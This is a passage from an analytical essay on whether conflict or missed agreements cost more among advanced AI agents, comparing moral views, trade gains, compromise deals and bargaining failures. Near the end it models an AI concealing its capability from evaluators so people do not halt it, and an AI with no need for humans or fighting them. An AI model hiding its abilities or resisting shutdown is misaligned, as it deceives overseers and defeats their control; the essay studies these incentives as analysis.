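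When goods and bads are aggregated separately, a tiny amount of harm can be decisive. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread across 10²² stars that devotes one star's worth of resources to bad things. If one good solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit on value, one equally bad solar system gets more than halfway to a matching lower limit, and the future loses over half its value.

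With no ceiling, they think a mostly great future is unlikely if bads weigh heavily and uncertain otherwise. In the second case, the main obstacle is disagreement rather than small threats. A mostly great future would require nearly all resources to go to one very specific use, and groups with different values probably won't agree on what that is. The 0.98 in the table is based on the assumption that they will.

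All of these views have awkward consequences. Under joint aggregation, the example in the table goes from nearly perfect to far below zero as w passes 99. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar case in which millions of galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, and adding one small utopia turns the total from worthless to mostly great. They consider separate aggregation without a floor perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, even though it makes the tiniest harms so important.

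### What each view implies for the asymmetry claim

Suppose two groups own the million star systems. A deal would add 10 percent to what they have, and a conflict would use 1 percent of their resources to carry out threats. Let S be the surplus from cooperation and L the loss from conflict. Conflict causes more of the expected shortfall than missed agreements do if the ratio of conflicts to missed agreements exceeds S/(S + L).

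For a classical utilitarian with a w of 1, S is 0.10 and L is 0.02, so conflict has to occur 83 times for every 100 missed agreements for its losses to outweigh the forgone gains. These threats alone don't come close to establishing the claim. A classical utilitarian could still accept it because of wars that destroy far more than 1 percent, or if the gains from cooperation turn out to be small.

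On a suffering-focused view with a w of 100, L is 1.01, and 9 conflicts for every 100 missed agreements are enough for the losses from conflict to outweigh the forgone gains. This assumes the missed deal would only have created more happiness. If it would have relieved suffering, as a deal on vaccines might, the same moral weight applies to S. Someone who cares mostly about suffering therefore can't assume missed agreements are unimportant, and has to compare how much suffering each kind of failure leaves.

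A ceiling on good can lead to either answer. With a million flourishing star systems, both groups are so close to the ceiling that 100,000 more add less than one ten-millionth of the maximum value. If the view has a matching floor and aggregates good and bad separately, the executed threats cancel almost all of the value, and one conflict for every 11 million missed agreements is enough to make the claim true. If it aggregates them jointly with a w of 1, the threats matter as little as the missed deal, and the claim requires about 82 conflicts for every 100 missed agreements.

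The ceiling also makes ordinary destruction less important. On this view, a war that wrecked a fifth of the star systems would lose almost no value, provided it caused no suffering. So someone who accepts a low ceiling and separate aggregation has good reason to worry about threats and extinction, but little reason to worry about waste. The gains from cooperation would matter much more if the groups had only one star system between them, because they would be well short of the ceiling.

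### Uncertainty about which view is right

Most people who think carefully about these views won't be certain of any of them. They could weight each view by how likely it is to be correct, but this requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal credence to three views and assign these illustrative values.

| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, much deeper or no floor |
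|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good life within one solar system | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 percent chance of the good solar system, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. People face a roughly similar choice if they can give up large gains from cooperation to avoid a small risk of catastrophic threats.

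One method averages across the rows. If we treat a near-best future as the best and a dystopia as the worst, the safe option is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Nearly all of the difference comes from the −10,000 value.

Another method is to find points on which two views seem to agree. The unbounded view and the view without a floor both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so it is natural to say that they agree about how bad the worst future is. Putting them on the same scale means multiplying every value in the unbounded column by 10,000, which makes the best future worth 10,000 on that view. The safe option is then worth about 167 on average and the ambitious one about 1,667. This rescaling doesn't change anyone's credences or any view's ranking of the futures.

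Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple average because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than previously thought. On the averaging method, this discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence on a choice of fixed size to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. They take another method more seriously, which adjusts the views so that their values have the same statistical spread. On their assumptions, it slightly favours the safe option. They don't draw a firm conclusion from any of these methods.

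One objection to acting on such calculations is that the view with the largest numbers determines the result. If w is infinite on one view, that view can outweigh all the others even at 1 percent credence. One could limit the influence of any single view, but the choice of limit would itself determine the result in many cases.

Most of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider are sensitive to value-destroying threats, which is part of their case for preventing them. But this doesn't establish the asymmetry claim, because a view can be sensitive to threats and even more sensitive to missed gains. If cooperation could double the value of the future, someone who gives most weight to the unbounded view that counts good and bad equally should care far more about a missed deal than about threats that use up 1 percent of resources.

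## How much AI agents could gain by cooperating

The asymmetry claim is easiest to believe if cooperation adds little to what agents would have had anyway. Economists have measured the gains from one kind of cooperation, trade between countries, and found them surprisingly small. The claimed gains from proposed cooperation between groups with different values are much larger, up to a thousandfold, but they rest on assumptions that are harder to check.

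### Trade between countries

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, calculated how much real income a country would lose if it stopped trading with the rest of the world. They showed that in a large class of economic models the answer depends on only two numbers. One is λ, the share of its spending that goes on its own goods. The other is e, the size of the trade elasticity, which measures how sharply buyers cut back on imports when trading becomes more expensive. The country loses a share of its income equal to

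1 − λ^(1/e).

In 2000, 93 percent of American spending went on American goods, and estimates of e ran from 5 to 10. By this formula, the United States would have lost between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of its income by giving up foreign trade. A country that spent only half its money at home would lose between 7 and 13 percent. The loss is smaller when e is high because buyers who readily give up imports must have good substitutes at home.

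Other methods give higher estimates of the American gains, at 2 to 8 percent of GDP, but even these are modest. If missing a deal lost AI agents 1.4 percent of what they would have had with it, one war of annihilation for every 70 missed deals would make war the larger source of expected loss.

Countries rarely stop trading altogether. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (Ossa 2014) models a less extreme failure, a worldwide trade war, using 2007 data for seven regions and 33 industries. Each government sets the tariffs that suit it best, giving more weight to income in politically influential industries. A tariff can push down the prices that foreign sellers charge and move profits to domestic firms, so a government that feared no retaliation would set tariffs averaging 62 percent. Its welfare would rise by 1.9 percent, while welfare elsewhere would fall by 0.7 percent on average. But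 when all governments set tariffs this way, trade collapses and welfare falls everywhere, by 2.9 percent on average.

This trade war is closer to peaceful non-agreement than to conflict, since governments tax imports without destroying anything, though the line isn't sharp because tariffs do harm foreign sellers. Ossa found that negotiations starting from a trade war would raise governments' welfare by 3.6 percent on average, while negotiations starting from actual 2007 tariffs would raise it by only 0.5 percent, because countries had already secured most of the gains. The expected shortfall includes only the gains that agents still miss.

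These figures probably understate the long-run gains from cooperation. Both models hold technology fixed, so they leave out any effect of trade on how fast people invent things or learn from each other. If trade raised annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, income would be about 10 percent higher after a century and 2.7 times as high after a thousand years.

The figures also assume that cooperation within a country continues. Americans who gave up foreign trade would still trade with each other. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, doubts that people could do much more than survive without some kind of trade, because technology, cities and culture all depend on specialised work. As a rough estimate, the formula implies that a household that buys 99 percent of what it uses would lose between 37 and 60 percent of its income if it had to provide everything for itself. If the loss is 60 percent,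 cooperation multiplies the household's income by 2.5, which makes S larger than the most a war could destroy. Even this may be too low, because the elasticities come from trade between countries, and a household that had to make its own medicine would probably do far worse.

How much AI agents could gain by cooperating depends on how easily they can replace what others provide. An agent that can copy its rivals' skills, or run another copy of itself for every task, would lose little by working alone. Agents that rely on each other's chips, energy or data would lose much more.

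### Compromise between different values

AI agents could also bargain over what the future should contain. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if wild habitats disappear. Whoever wins will control the future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values a win at 100 and a loss at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

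They could instead agree that the welfarists remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects. The welfarists would keep some of every species and add robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik suggests that each side might value this arrangement at about 60. Each side would then gain 10 points, or a fifth, because the two care most about different things.

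The 10 points are S + L for each side, since the alternative is a fight for control. If the sides could also split the land and leave each other alone, and each valued that at 55, S and L would both be 5 points per side. The example leaves out any damage from the fight itself, which would increase L. It also caps each side's outcome at 100, so two equally matched rivals can at most double what they expect from a fight.

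Deals of this kind are examples of what Ord calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out. Both would prefer the $2,000 to go to Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, so they agree to send it there.

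The deal can work even if they disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then believes that the two donations together would help their cause as much as $500 to their side alone. Each should still take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

The trade is difficult because Rebecca has to trust that Christopher sent his money to Oxfam and that he would otherwise have given it to the gun control campaign. Contracts and receipts can help show that he paid, but not what he would have done otherwise. AI agents that can read each other's code might be able to check both. Ord also worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop, which is close to extortion. He thinks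 the gains from moral trade could be large but doubts that they could match those from ordinary trade, partly because trust is a problem and partly because one kind of trade may be enough to get most of the benefit.

Monitoring a partner is even harder over very long distances. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes ours, would take 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even if they travelled as radio signals. Agents in distant galaxies could also break a deal, and no one could stop them. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone sets out. If he is right, failing to agree early could permanently forfeit most of these gains.

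Some agents would rather fight for everything than split it. Suppose an agent values a happy brain by the square of its size. If all the matter within reach would make a brain worth 100, half of it would make one worth only 25, while an even chance of getting everything is worth 50. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Ord suggests tossing a coin when two people can't find a compromise on a one-off project. Two of these agents could also avoid a war by tossing a coin for everything, but the loser would have to honour a result that left it with nothing.

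In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a deal with much larger gains. Most people might be satisfied with a pleasant life in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happiness. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

This works because the majority doesn't care much about distant galaxies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain when both groups value resources linearly (each extra galaxy matters as much as the first) and want very specific things done with them. If each group owns half the galaxies, it already gets half of what it could ever want. A compromise beats that only if both groups consider some shared use more than half as good as their own favourite use. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might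 manage this by creating beings with plenty of both. But if Annie and Bob worship different gods, they can't hold one service for both. Either of them might gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, even though Annie and Bob have more in common with each other.

### A thousand times as much to share

Rivals might also be less interested in fighting if resources were far more plentiful. Eric Drexler, who researches advanced technology, made this argument in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in London. He expects advanced AI to increase productive capacity enormously. If people's resources grew a thousandfold, he argued, a rival would gain little by trying to grab nearly all of them and would risk a great deal.

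A later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, makes the argument using logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Suppose two actors each hold half of everything and the total is about to grow by half. If one of them takes 90 percent of the new total, the other has less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold instead, an actor left with 10 percent still has 200 times as much as before.

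To test how much this changes the temptation to seize a larger share, suppose an actor can either accept a secure half of the new total or try to take 90 percent. If the attempt fails, it keeps only what it has today. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which the actor would still try.

| How the actor values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
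| Logarithmically | 59% | 8% |
| In proportion to the amount | 71% | 44% |

With thousandfold growth, even a fairly small risk of failure deters an actor with logarithmic utility. An actor with linear values would still accept a 44 percent chance of failure, so the argument is much weaker for AI systems with such values.

It also depends on when the actors decide. Growing a thousandfold takes about seventeen successive increases of 50%. If actors bargained over each increase separately, they would be in the left-hand column every time. The essay acknowledges this, and assumes that decision-makers effectively face a single choice about the entire expansion. In his talk, Drexler said policymakers didn't yet take such growth seriously, and he wanted people to prepare plans for when they did.

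The essay names other limits. Some people want higher status than others or power over them, and extra wealth doesn't satisfy all of them. Rivals might also fear how the other side will use its new resources. The essay claims that stable defences are possible even when some actors have much more than others, but it defers the detailed argument.

How this bears on the asymmetry claim depends on whether the growth requires cooperation. If it does, failing to reach a deal forfeits nearly all of it, and S is huge. But if AI would make everyone a thousand times richer even without a deal, the growth raises the value of peaceful non-agreement, and so raises the amount a war could destroy.

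The assumption of logarithmic utility, which makes a secure share so attractive, also makes ruin extremely bad. A war that left an actor with a thousandth of its present wealth would reduce its utility by as much as thousandfold growth would increase it, and the loss grows without limit as wealth approaches zero.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear values leave little room for the compromises that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, but they allow another kind of deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good.

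If they act separately, everyone runs self-simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up that unit but benefits from a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth of a unit to them, for a total of 1,000 units. S is therefore 999 units per person. A war that destroyed everything would take away the 1 unit each person had without a deal and forfeit the 999 units from the deal, leaving them 1,000 units short of the best agreement. A missed agreement would leave them 999 units short. Even if the forfeited deal is counted as part of the loss from war, wars would have to be almost as common as missed agreements to account for most of the expected loss. The destruction alone could never account for most of it, however common wars became.

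However, each person would do even better by keeping her galaxy for self-simulations while everyone else switches, which would get her about 1,001 units. If they all reason this way, they are back to 1 unit each, even though nobody has attacked anybody. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and they call something that benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it, a public good.

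Forethought thinks taxation is the most promising solution to free-riding. Voluntary contracts look less promising. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90 percent must sign, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them. Advanced minds could also stop themselves from caring about the shared good to avoid being asked to pay for it. An organiser could respond by promising in advance to include in the contract everyone who had ever cared about the good, but then organisers and free-riders would race to commit first.

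Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. On this view, a person can expect many others to contribute to the shared good if she does, but not otherwise. The gains could be enormous because there may be so many of these decision-makers. But she has a reason to contribute only if she accepts this way of making decisions and believes that enough others think like her.

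The thousandfold gain depends on the numbers chosen. With linear values, it is roughly the number of people who cooperate divided by how many times more they value their private good. Forethought's second example has 10 billion people, total wealth of $100 trillion, and basic needs that matter a great deal at first but less and less as people satisfy them. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

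where x is what they spend on their own basic needs, y is what they spend on self-simulations, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. All three are in dollars.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal wealth, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
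| 10 billion people with equal wealth, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

By the formula, a person gets 260 units of utility when people act separately and 505 when they act together. Cooperation therefore redirects almost all spending but doesn't quite double anyone's utility. People in this example value self-simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so if there were fewer than 5 billion of them, they would spend nothing on the shared good even if they could cooperate. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

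The argument also fails for some kinds of preferences. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes, which is roughly how they behave today, making those causes more effective doesn't change how much they spend. People also can't cooperate this way if they share no values, and the values they do share could be bad, such as a wish to punish wrongdoers excessively.

Forethought also acknowledges that once people cooperate on shared goals, it may become easier to threaten them all with something they all dislike. Forethought doesn't think this would make them worse off overall by their own standards. But people who care mainly about preventing suffering would face the same risk of threats being carried out while benefiting less from cooperation.

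### When one side no longer needs the other

Trade can't protect people if they have nothing an AI wants. Mohseni models how the gains from exchange between humans and AI change as the AI becomes more independent. The two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level, which ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

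If an AI keeps everything and works alone, it produces θ times its full output. If it leaves people a share x large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x times its full output. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

The share of resources that people need depends on how productive AI makes the resources they hold. If AI makes them five times as productive, the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare implies that people need 20 percent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that is 50 percent independent would be willing to leave them up to 50 percent, so an exchange can benefit both sides. An AI that is 90 percent independent would leave them at most 10 percent, so exchange alone can't restore their earlier standard of living.

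The model's main result is that a mutually beneficial exchange is possible only while θ is below both 1 minus the share people need and 1 minus the share that keeps them productive. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without people's help.

Even when a good exchange is possible, people might not get one. An AI with all the bargaining power gives them just enough to keep them working, or what they would have had without a deal if that is more. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, competition leaves each group with only what it would have had without a deal. Only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere keep their leverage.

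People might also have leverage if they can harm the AI. In the example with 90 percent independence, if people could destroy 15 percent of the AI's potential output, it would be willing to leave them up to 25 percent to avoid a fight. But the same amount of damage is a smaller share of a more capable AI's output, so this leverage also shrinks unless people's ability to do harm grows as fast.

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, it will leave them well off only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1 in the AI's goals, with the remaining weight on the AI's own output. If people need 20 percent of the resources and the AI can produce 10 units of output with all of them, the weight on human welfare must be at least 0.76, rising to at least 0.997 if the AI can produce 1,000 units. The figures depend on the units, but on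 any fixed scale the required weight approaches 1 as long as the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work might keep people useful, and an AI with limited goals might have no use for what people own and so leave them alone. If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight needn't approach 1.

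If Mohseni's assumptions hold, the gains from trade between people and an uncaring AI shrink to zero, so even a modest loss from conflict would outweigh them. This supports the claim that conflict losses exceed forgone gains between people and such an AI, but not between two AI agents that still need each other. People could also lose nearly everything in a peaceful settlement, and work on preventing war would not help them then.

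The model also includes a missed gain that could be very large. Suppose people and an AI now get 5 units each, and a more capable AI would raise the total to 100. The AI would promise people 10 of these, but they expect it to be strong enough later to leave them only 3. If it can't make a binding promise, they halt its development, and together the two sides forfeit 90 units without any conflict. Mohseni suggests creating ways to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development, since an AI that is already stronger will demand better terms for itself.

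Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, in the hope that repeated trade with people could keep the peace. An AI that attacked people would then lose all future trade with them. Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to the AI, and it gives each year's gains 5 percent less weight than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 20 units, so the AI would gain from an attack that ended trade only if the attack brought it more than 20. If trade were worth only 0.1 units a year, the AI would gain from any such attack that brought it more than 2.

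S and the probability of conflict are therefore linked, and work that increases the gains from cooperation may also prevent wars. Counting only the extra trade would underestimate the value of that work. But the same link makes the loss of trade more dangerous, since an AI that needs people less has less reason to avoid attacking them. The most capable AIs could do the most damage in a conflict. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside these AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

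### Agreements not to race

Some agreements are valuable because they avert a disaster. Two countries might each develop AI faster than they can make it safe because each fears the other will develop it first. If one loses control of an AI system as a result, everyone could die even though neither country attacked the other. Peace without a deal would then be almost as bad as a war of annihilation, and most of the loss would count as S.

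Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when an agreement not to race would last. They study devices built into AI chips that could prove how people have used the chips or block forbidden uses. In their model, two powers have agreed to common rules on AI development. Either can cheat in secret, but once the other finds out, both abandon the rules and race.

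Each power values the agreement at 1 and winning the race at U. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the power that cheated first wins with probability q. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither power has a reason to cheat as long as

U × (1 − d) × q < 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives a power more than a 74 percent chance of winning, and they think the devices could expose cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely. They base the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because the survey didn't ask specifically about a world without coordination.

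The result depends heavily on how much the powers want to win. If U is 2, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile, unless the chance of catastrophe is also higher. The same inequality applies to a power deciding whether to join. With the original values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is above 1. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if its rival offered enough concessions.

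If the risk is high enough, even a power that is sure to win the race gains nothing by cheating. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when the risk, d, is above 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct threshold is one in three rather than two in three, so the agreement is easier to sustain than they suggest.

We can use the same model to compare a missed agreement with a war. The agreement is worth a combined 2 to the powers. If they race from the start, one of them wins unless there is a catastrophe, so the race is worth a combined 1.5 × (1 − d). If the worst outcome is worth 0, a separate war can destroy at most the value of the race.

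| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Combined value of racing | S | Most that a separate war could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

As the race becomes more dangerous, the powers lose more by failing to agree, and there is less left for a war to destroy. S becomes the larger of the two when the chance of catastrophe passes one in three, and at the same point cheating stops being worthwhile at any odds. If both powers believed the risk was this high, they would have little reason to race except distrust. The more likely reason for failing to agree is that at least one of them thinks the risk is lower.

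Aarne and Petrie count a destructive war between the racing powers as a catastrophe, along with loss of control over AI and catastrophic misuse. Any risk from such a war belongs in L, which would make S smaller than the table shows. They also admit that a country would probably rather lose to a human rival than have AI destroy everyone. Losing would then be worth more than 0, so racing would be less bad, and more tempting, than in the model.

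## How likely conflict is compared with missed agreements

Conflict's share of the expected shortfall depends on how often agents fight instead of walking away. In his 2022 series on conflict between AGIs, Clifton names three reasons rational agents might fight when they would all be better off with a deal: private information, inability to commit, and incompatible commitments. He believes this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. Each can also make a bargain fail peacefully.

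### Private information

An agent often knows more than its rival about its own strength or willingness to fight. Suppose Country A wants a disputed region that it values at 100 points. Country B will always give up half of it, and will give up all of it if B is too weak to fight, which A thinks is 60 percent likely. If war is worth nothing to A, demanding everything is worth 60 points on average and demanding half is worth 50. So A demands everything and accepts a 40 percent chance of war, even though both sides would prefer an equal split to war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

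The same gamble can lead to a missed agreement without conflict. Suppose an agent selling a month of computing time would accept anything above $4 million, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $4.5 million or $6 million. Asking for $6 million gains it $1 million on average, while asking for $4.5 million gains it only half a million. So it asks for $6 million, and half the time the buyer refuses and the machines sit idle. Hammond and colleagues cite a classic economics result that nobody can guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller each privately know how much they value a good. They add that general progress in AI may not solve such problems by default, because they come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

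If war were worth −50 points to Country A instead of zero, demanding everything would be worth only 40 on average, and A would settle for half. Private information should therefore cause fewer wars when the side making the demand has more to lose from war. The seller of computing time has much less reason to be careful, because a failed sale leaves it where it started.

### Inability to commit

Agents that know everything relevant about each other may still fight because neither can rely on the other to keep a deal. In one of Clifton's examples, two countries both want a holy site that they can't divide. They could draw lots for it, but unless something bound the loser to accept the result, it would have no reason to do so instead of fighting.

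The same lack of trust prevents ordinary trades. A buyer who doubts that a supplier will deliver won't pay in advance, and a supplier who doubts that the buyer will pay won't ship first. If neither can force the other to keep its side of the deal, they lose the sale but don't fight.

### Incompatible commitments

Agents that can bind themselves face a different danger, because each may have to choose its commitment before it knows the other's. Fearon's account of war leaves out this cause because he assumes that states will settle on an efficient outcome when one is available. Clifton assumes only that agents do their best given what they believe, and they may be wrong about each other. Incompatible commitments lead to a missed meeting when two AI assistants insist on different time slots, and to a fight when two armies have orders to take the same desert.

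The game between Aliceland and Bobbesia shows how the badness of war affects how often it happens. A country gets 2 if it alone demands the desert, 0 if only the other does, and 1 if neither does. The table gives results for different payoffs of war, assuming that each country correctly anticipates how often the other will make a demand.

| Payoff of war to each country | How often each demands the desert | Chance of war | Average loss from war to each, compared with a peaceful split |
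|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| −9 | 10% | 1% | 0.10 |
| −99 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

In this model, worse wars are so much rarer that they add less to the expected loss. This weakens the asymmetry claim if the model describes AI agents well, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The model counts only harm that the countries care about, so a war that mainly kills bystanders could be both terrible and common. It also assumes that each country correctly judges how likely its rival is to demand the desert. When war is worth −99, a country should demand the desert if it thinks there is less than a 1 percent chance that its rival will too. If both countries think this, both demand it and war is certain.

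### Why advanced AIs might rarely fight

Unlike state leaders, AI agents may be able to let others inspect something like their minds. Clifton suggests that AGIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts study the copies until the counterparts understood which commitments were in place. Two AGIs could also make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty's terms. He calls this a "value handshake".

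Agents will sometimes all reveal their strength simply because they can prove it. The strongest agents offer proof because it makes their rivals give in. Everyone then knows that the agents who offered no proof are weaker, so the strongest of the rest gain by offering proof too, and so on down the line.

This fails when proving strength exposes a weakness. An agent whose power comes from a secret weapon may not want to show it to a rival who could copy it. But the agent could agree to reveal the secret only if the rival first commits not to exploit it and to settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would. Alternatively, each side's copies could inspect the other's and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. Clifton cites his work with DiGiovanni showing that agents who can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always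 have an efficient equilibrium, an outcome from which neither would gain by departing alone, though they won't necessarily choose it.

Clifton thinks these abilities could arrive too late. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can design a successor or examine a rival's inner workings, in which case they would be little better than people at avoiding one. They might also be under pressure not to spend time making themselves transparent. If that takes an AGI six months and its rival gets stronger in the meantime, the transparent AGI may have no bargaining power left.

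Verification may also have limits that intelligence can't remove. Clifton imagines far-future civilisations so complex that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. A civilisation could also reveal false information, which might be just as hard to check. Present methods are still far from any such limit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack it first, lists several unsolved problems, including that training sometimes fails to make AI systems behave as intended and that countries would need new technical methods to prove to each other that their systems have particular properties.

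Even perfect transparency wouldn't fully solve the problem of incompatible commitments. An agent can inspect a rival's commitments only once they exist, and it may have to make its own first. Clifton thinks a series of fallbacks could help. For example, the agents could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if their demands clash, and to a third if the second fails. Safe Pareto improvements are another kind of fallback, but they also work only if the agents can trust each other's commitments.

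The case for expecting peace is fairly strong for mature AIs that have had time to study each other, and much weaker for the first powerful ones. But agents that can inspect each other and sign binding treaties should also miss fewer agreements. If these abilities reduced wars and missed agreements by the same proportion, the total loss from both would shrink, but war's share of it would stay the same.

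### Spite

Spite leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to war, which makes bluffs and clashing demands more dangerous. A spiteful agent will also turn down profitable trades. For example, an agent that counts each dollar its rival gains as a 50-cent loss to itself will refuse a trade that gives it $1 million and its rival $3 million. Spite therefore makes both conflict and missed agreements more likely, but only conflict gives the spiteful agent the satisfaction of seeing its rival harmed.

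Clifton worries that training could produce spite by accident. If developers train two agents together and keep whichever scores higher, an agent that gives up one point to deprive the other of three improves its chance of being kept, so the process rewards harming others. Developers could reduce this pressure by rewarding each agent for its own score instead of its rank, even without knowing exactly what goals the agents will end up with.

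Human negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. An AI that observes this mistake might interpret it as a wish to see the other side lose, and then bargain spitefully for the people it represents.

### War between people and AI

Goldstein argues that people and AIs are unusually likely to fight if the AIs have roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with ours. He acknowledges that most conflicts of interest don't end in violence, but he thinks those with AI could be an exception, because each side will find it hard to judge the other's strength or trust its promises.

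Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side would have a record to learn from. AI test scores can't be converted into odds of victory, and biological weapons may not work against machines. Goldstein considers the objection that this lack of evidence might leave both sides equally unsure, so that they reach the same estimate of those odds. He replies that people and AIs may reason from evidence in very different ways, and that people may be overconfident because they find it hard to imagine AI as anything but a docile tool.

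Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, people think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, and the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance. People expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original resources from war and the AI expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Together they expect 1.12, more than there is to share, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

However, disagreement about the odds of winning is less likely to cause war when war is more destructive. If both sides know that war would destroy 60 percent of the resources, then even a side certain of victory expects only 40 percent from fighting and would prefer an equal split. Overconfidence about winning can't by itself explain a war that destroys more than half of what the two sides are fighting over, because they would also have to underestimate the damage.

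An AI may also have reason to hide its strength. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt a very capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 units to the AI, and evaluators catch half of all attempts to hide ability. The AI then gains on average by appearing weaker than it is, as long as it loses less than 5 units by hiding. An AI that cares about people would have the same incentive if it values continuing, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

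Goldstein's other main worry is shifts in power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from gaining weapons that would have changed the balance of power between them. People could be in a similar position to Israel's if AI systems were about to become much stronger.

Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of winning a war against an AI now, but will have only a 20 percent chance next period. The resources at stake are worth 1 in each period. A war now would settle who gets them in both periods, but would destroy 20 percent of them in each. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to people. To keep the peace, the AI could offer them everything in the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period a war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, and the AI would have no reason to leave them more than that. Peace is worth at most 1.16 to them,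 so they attack.

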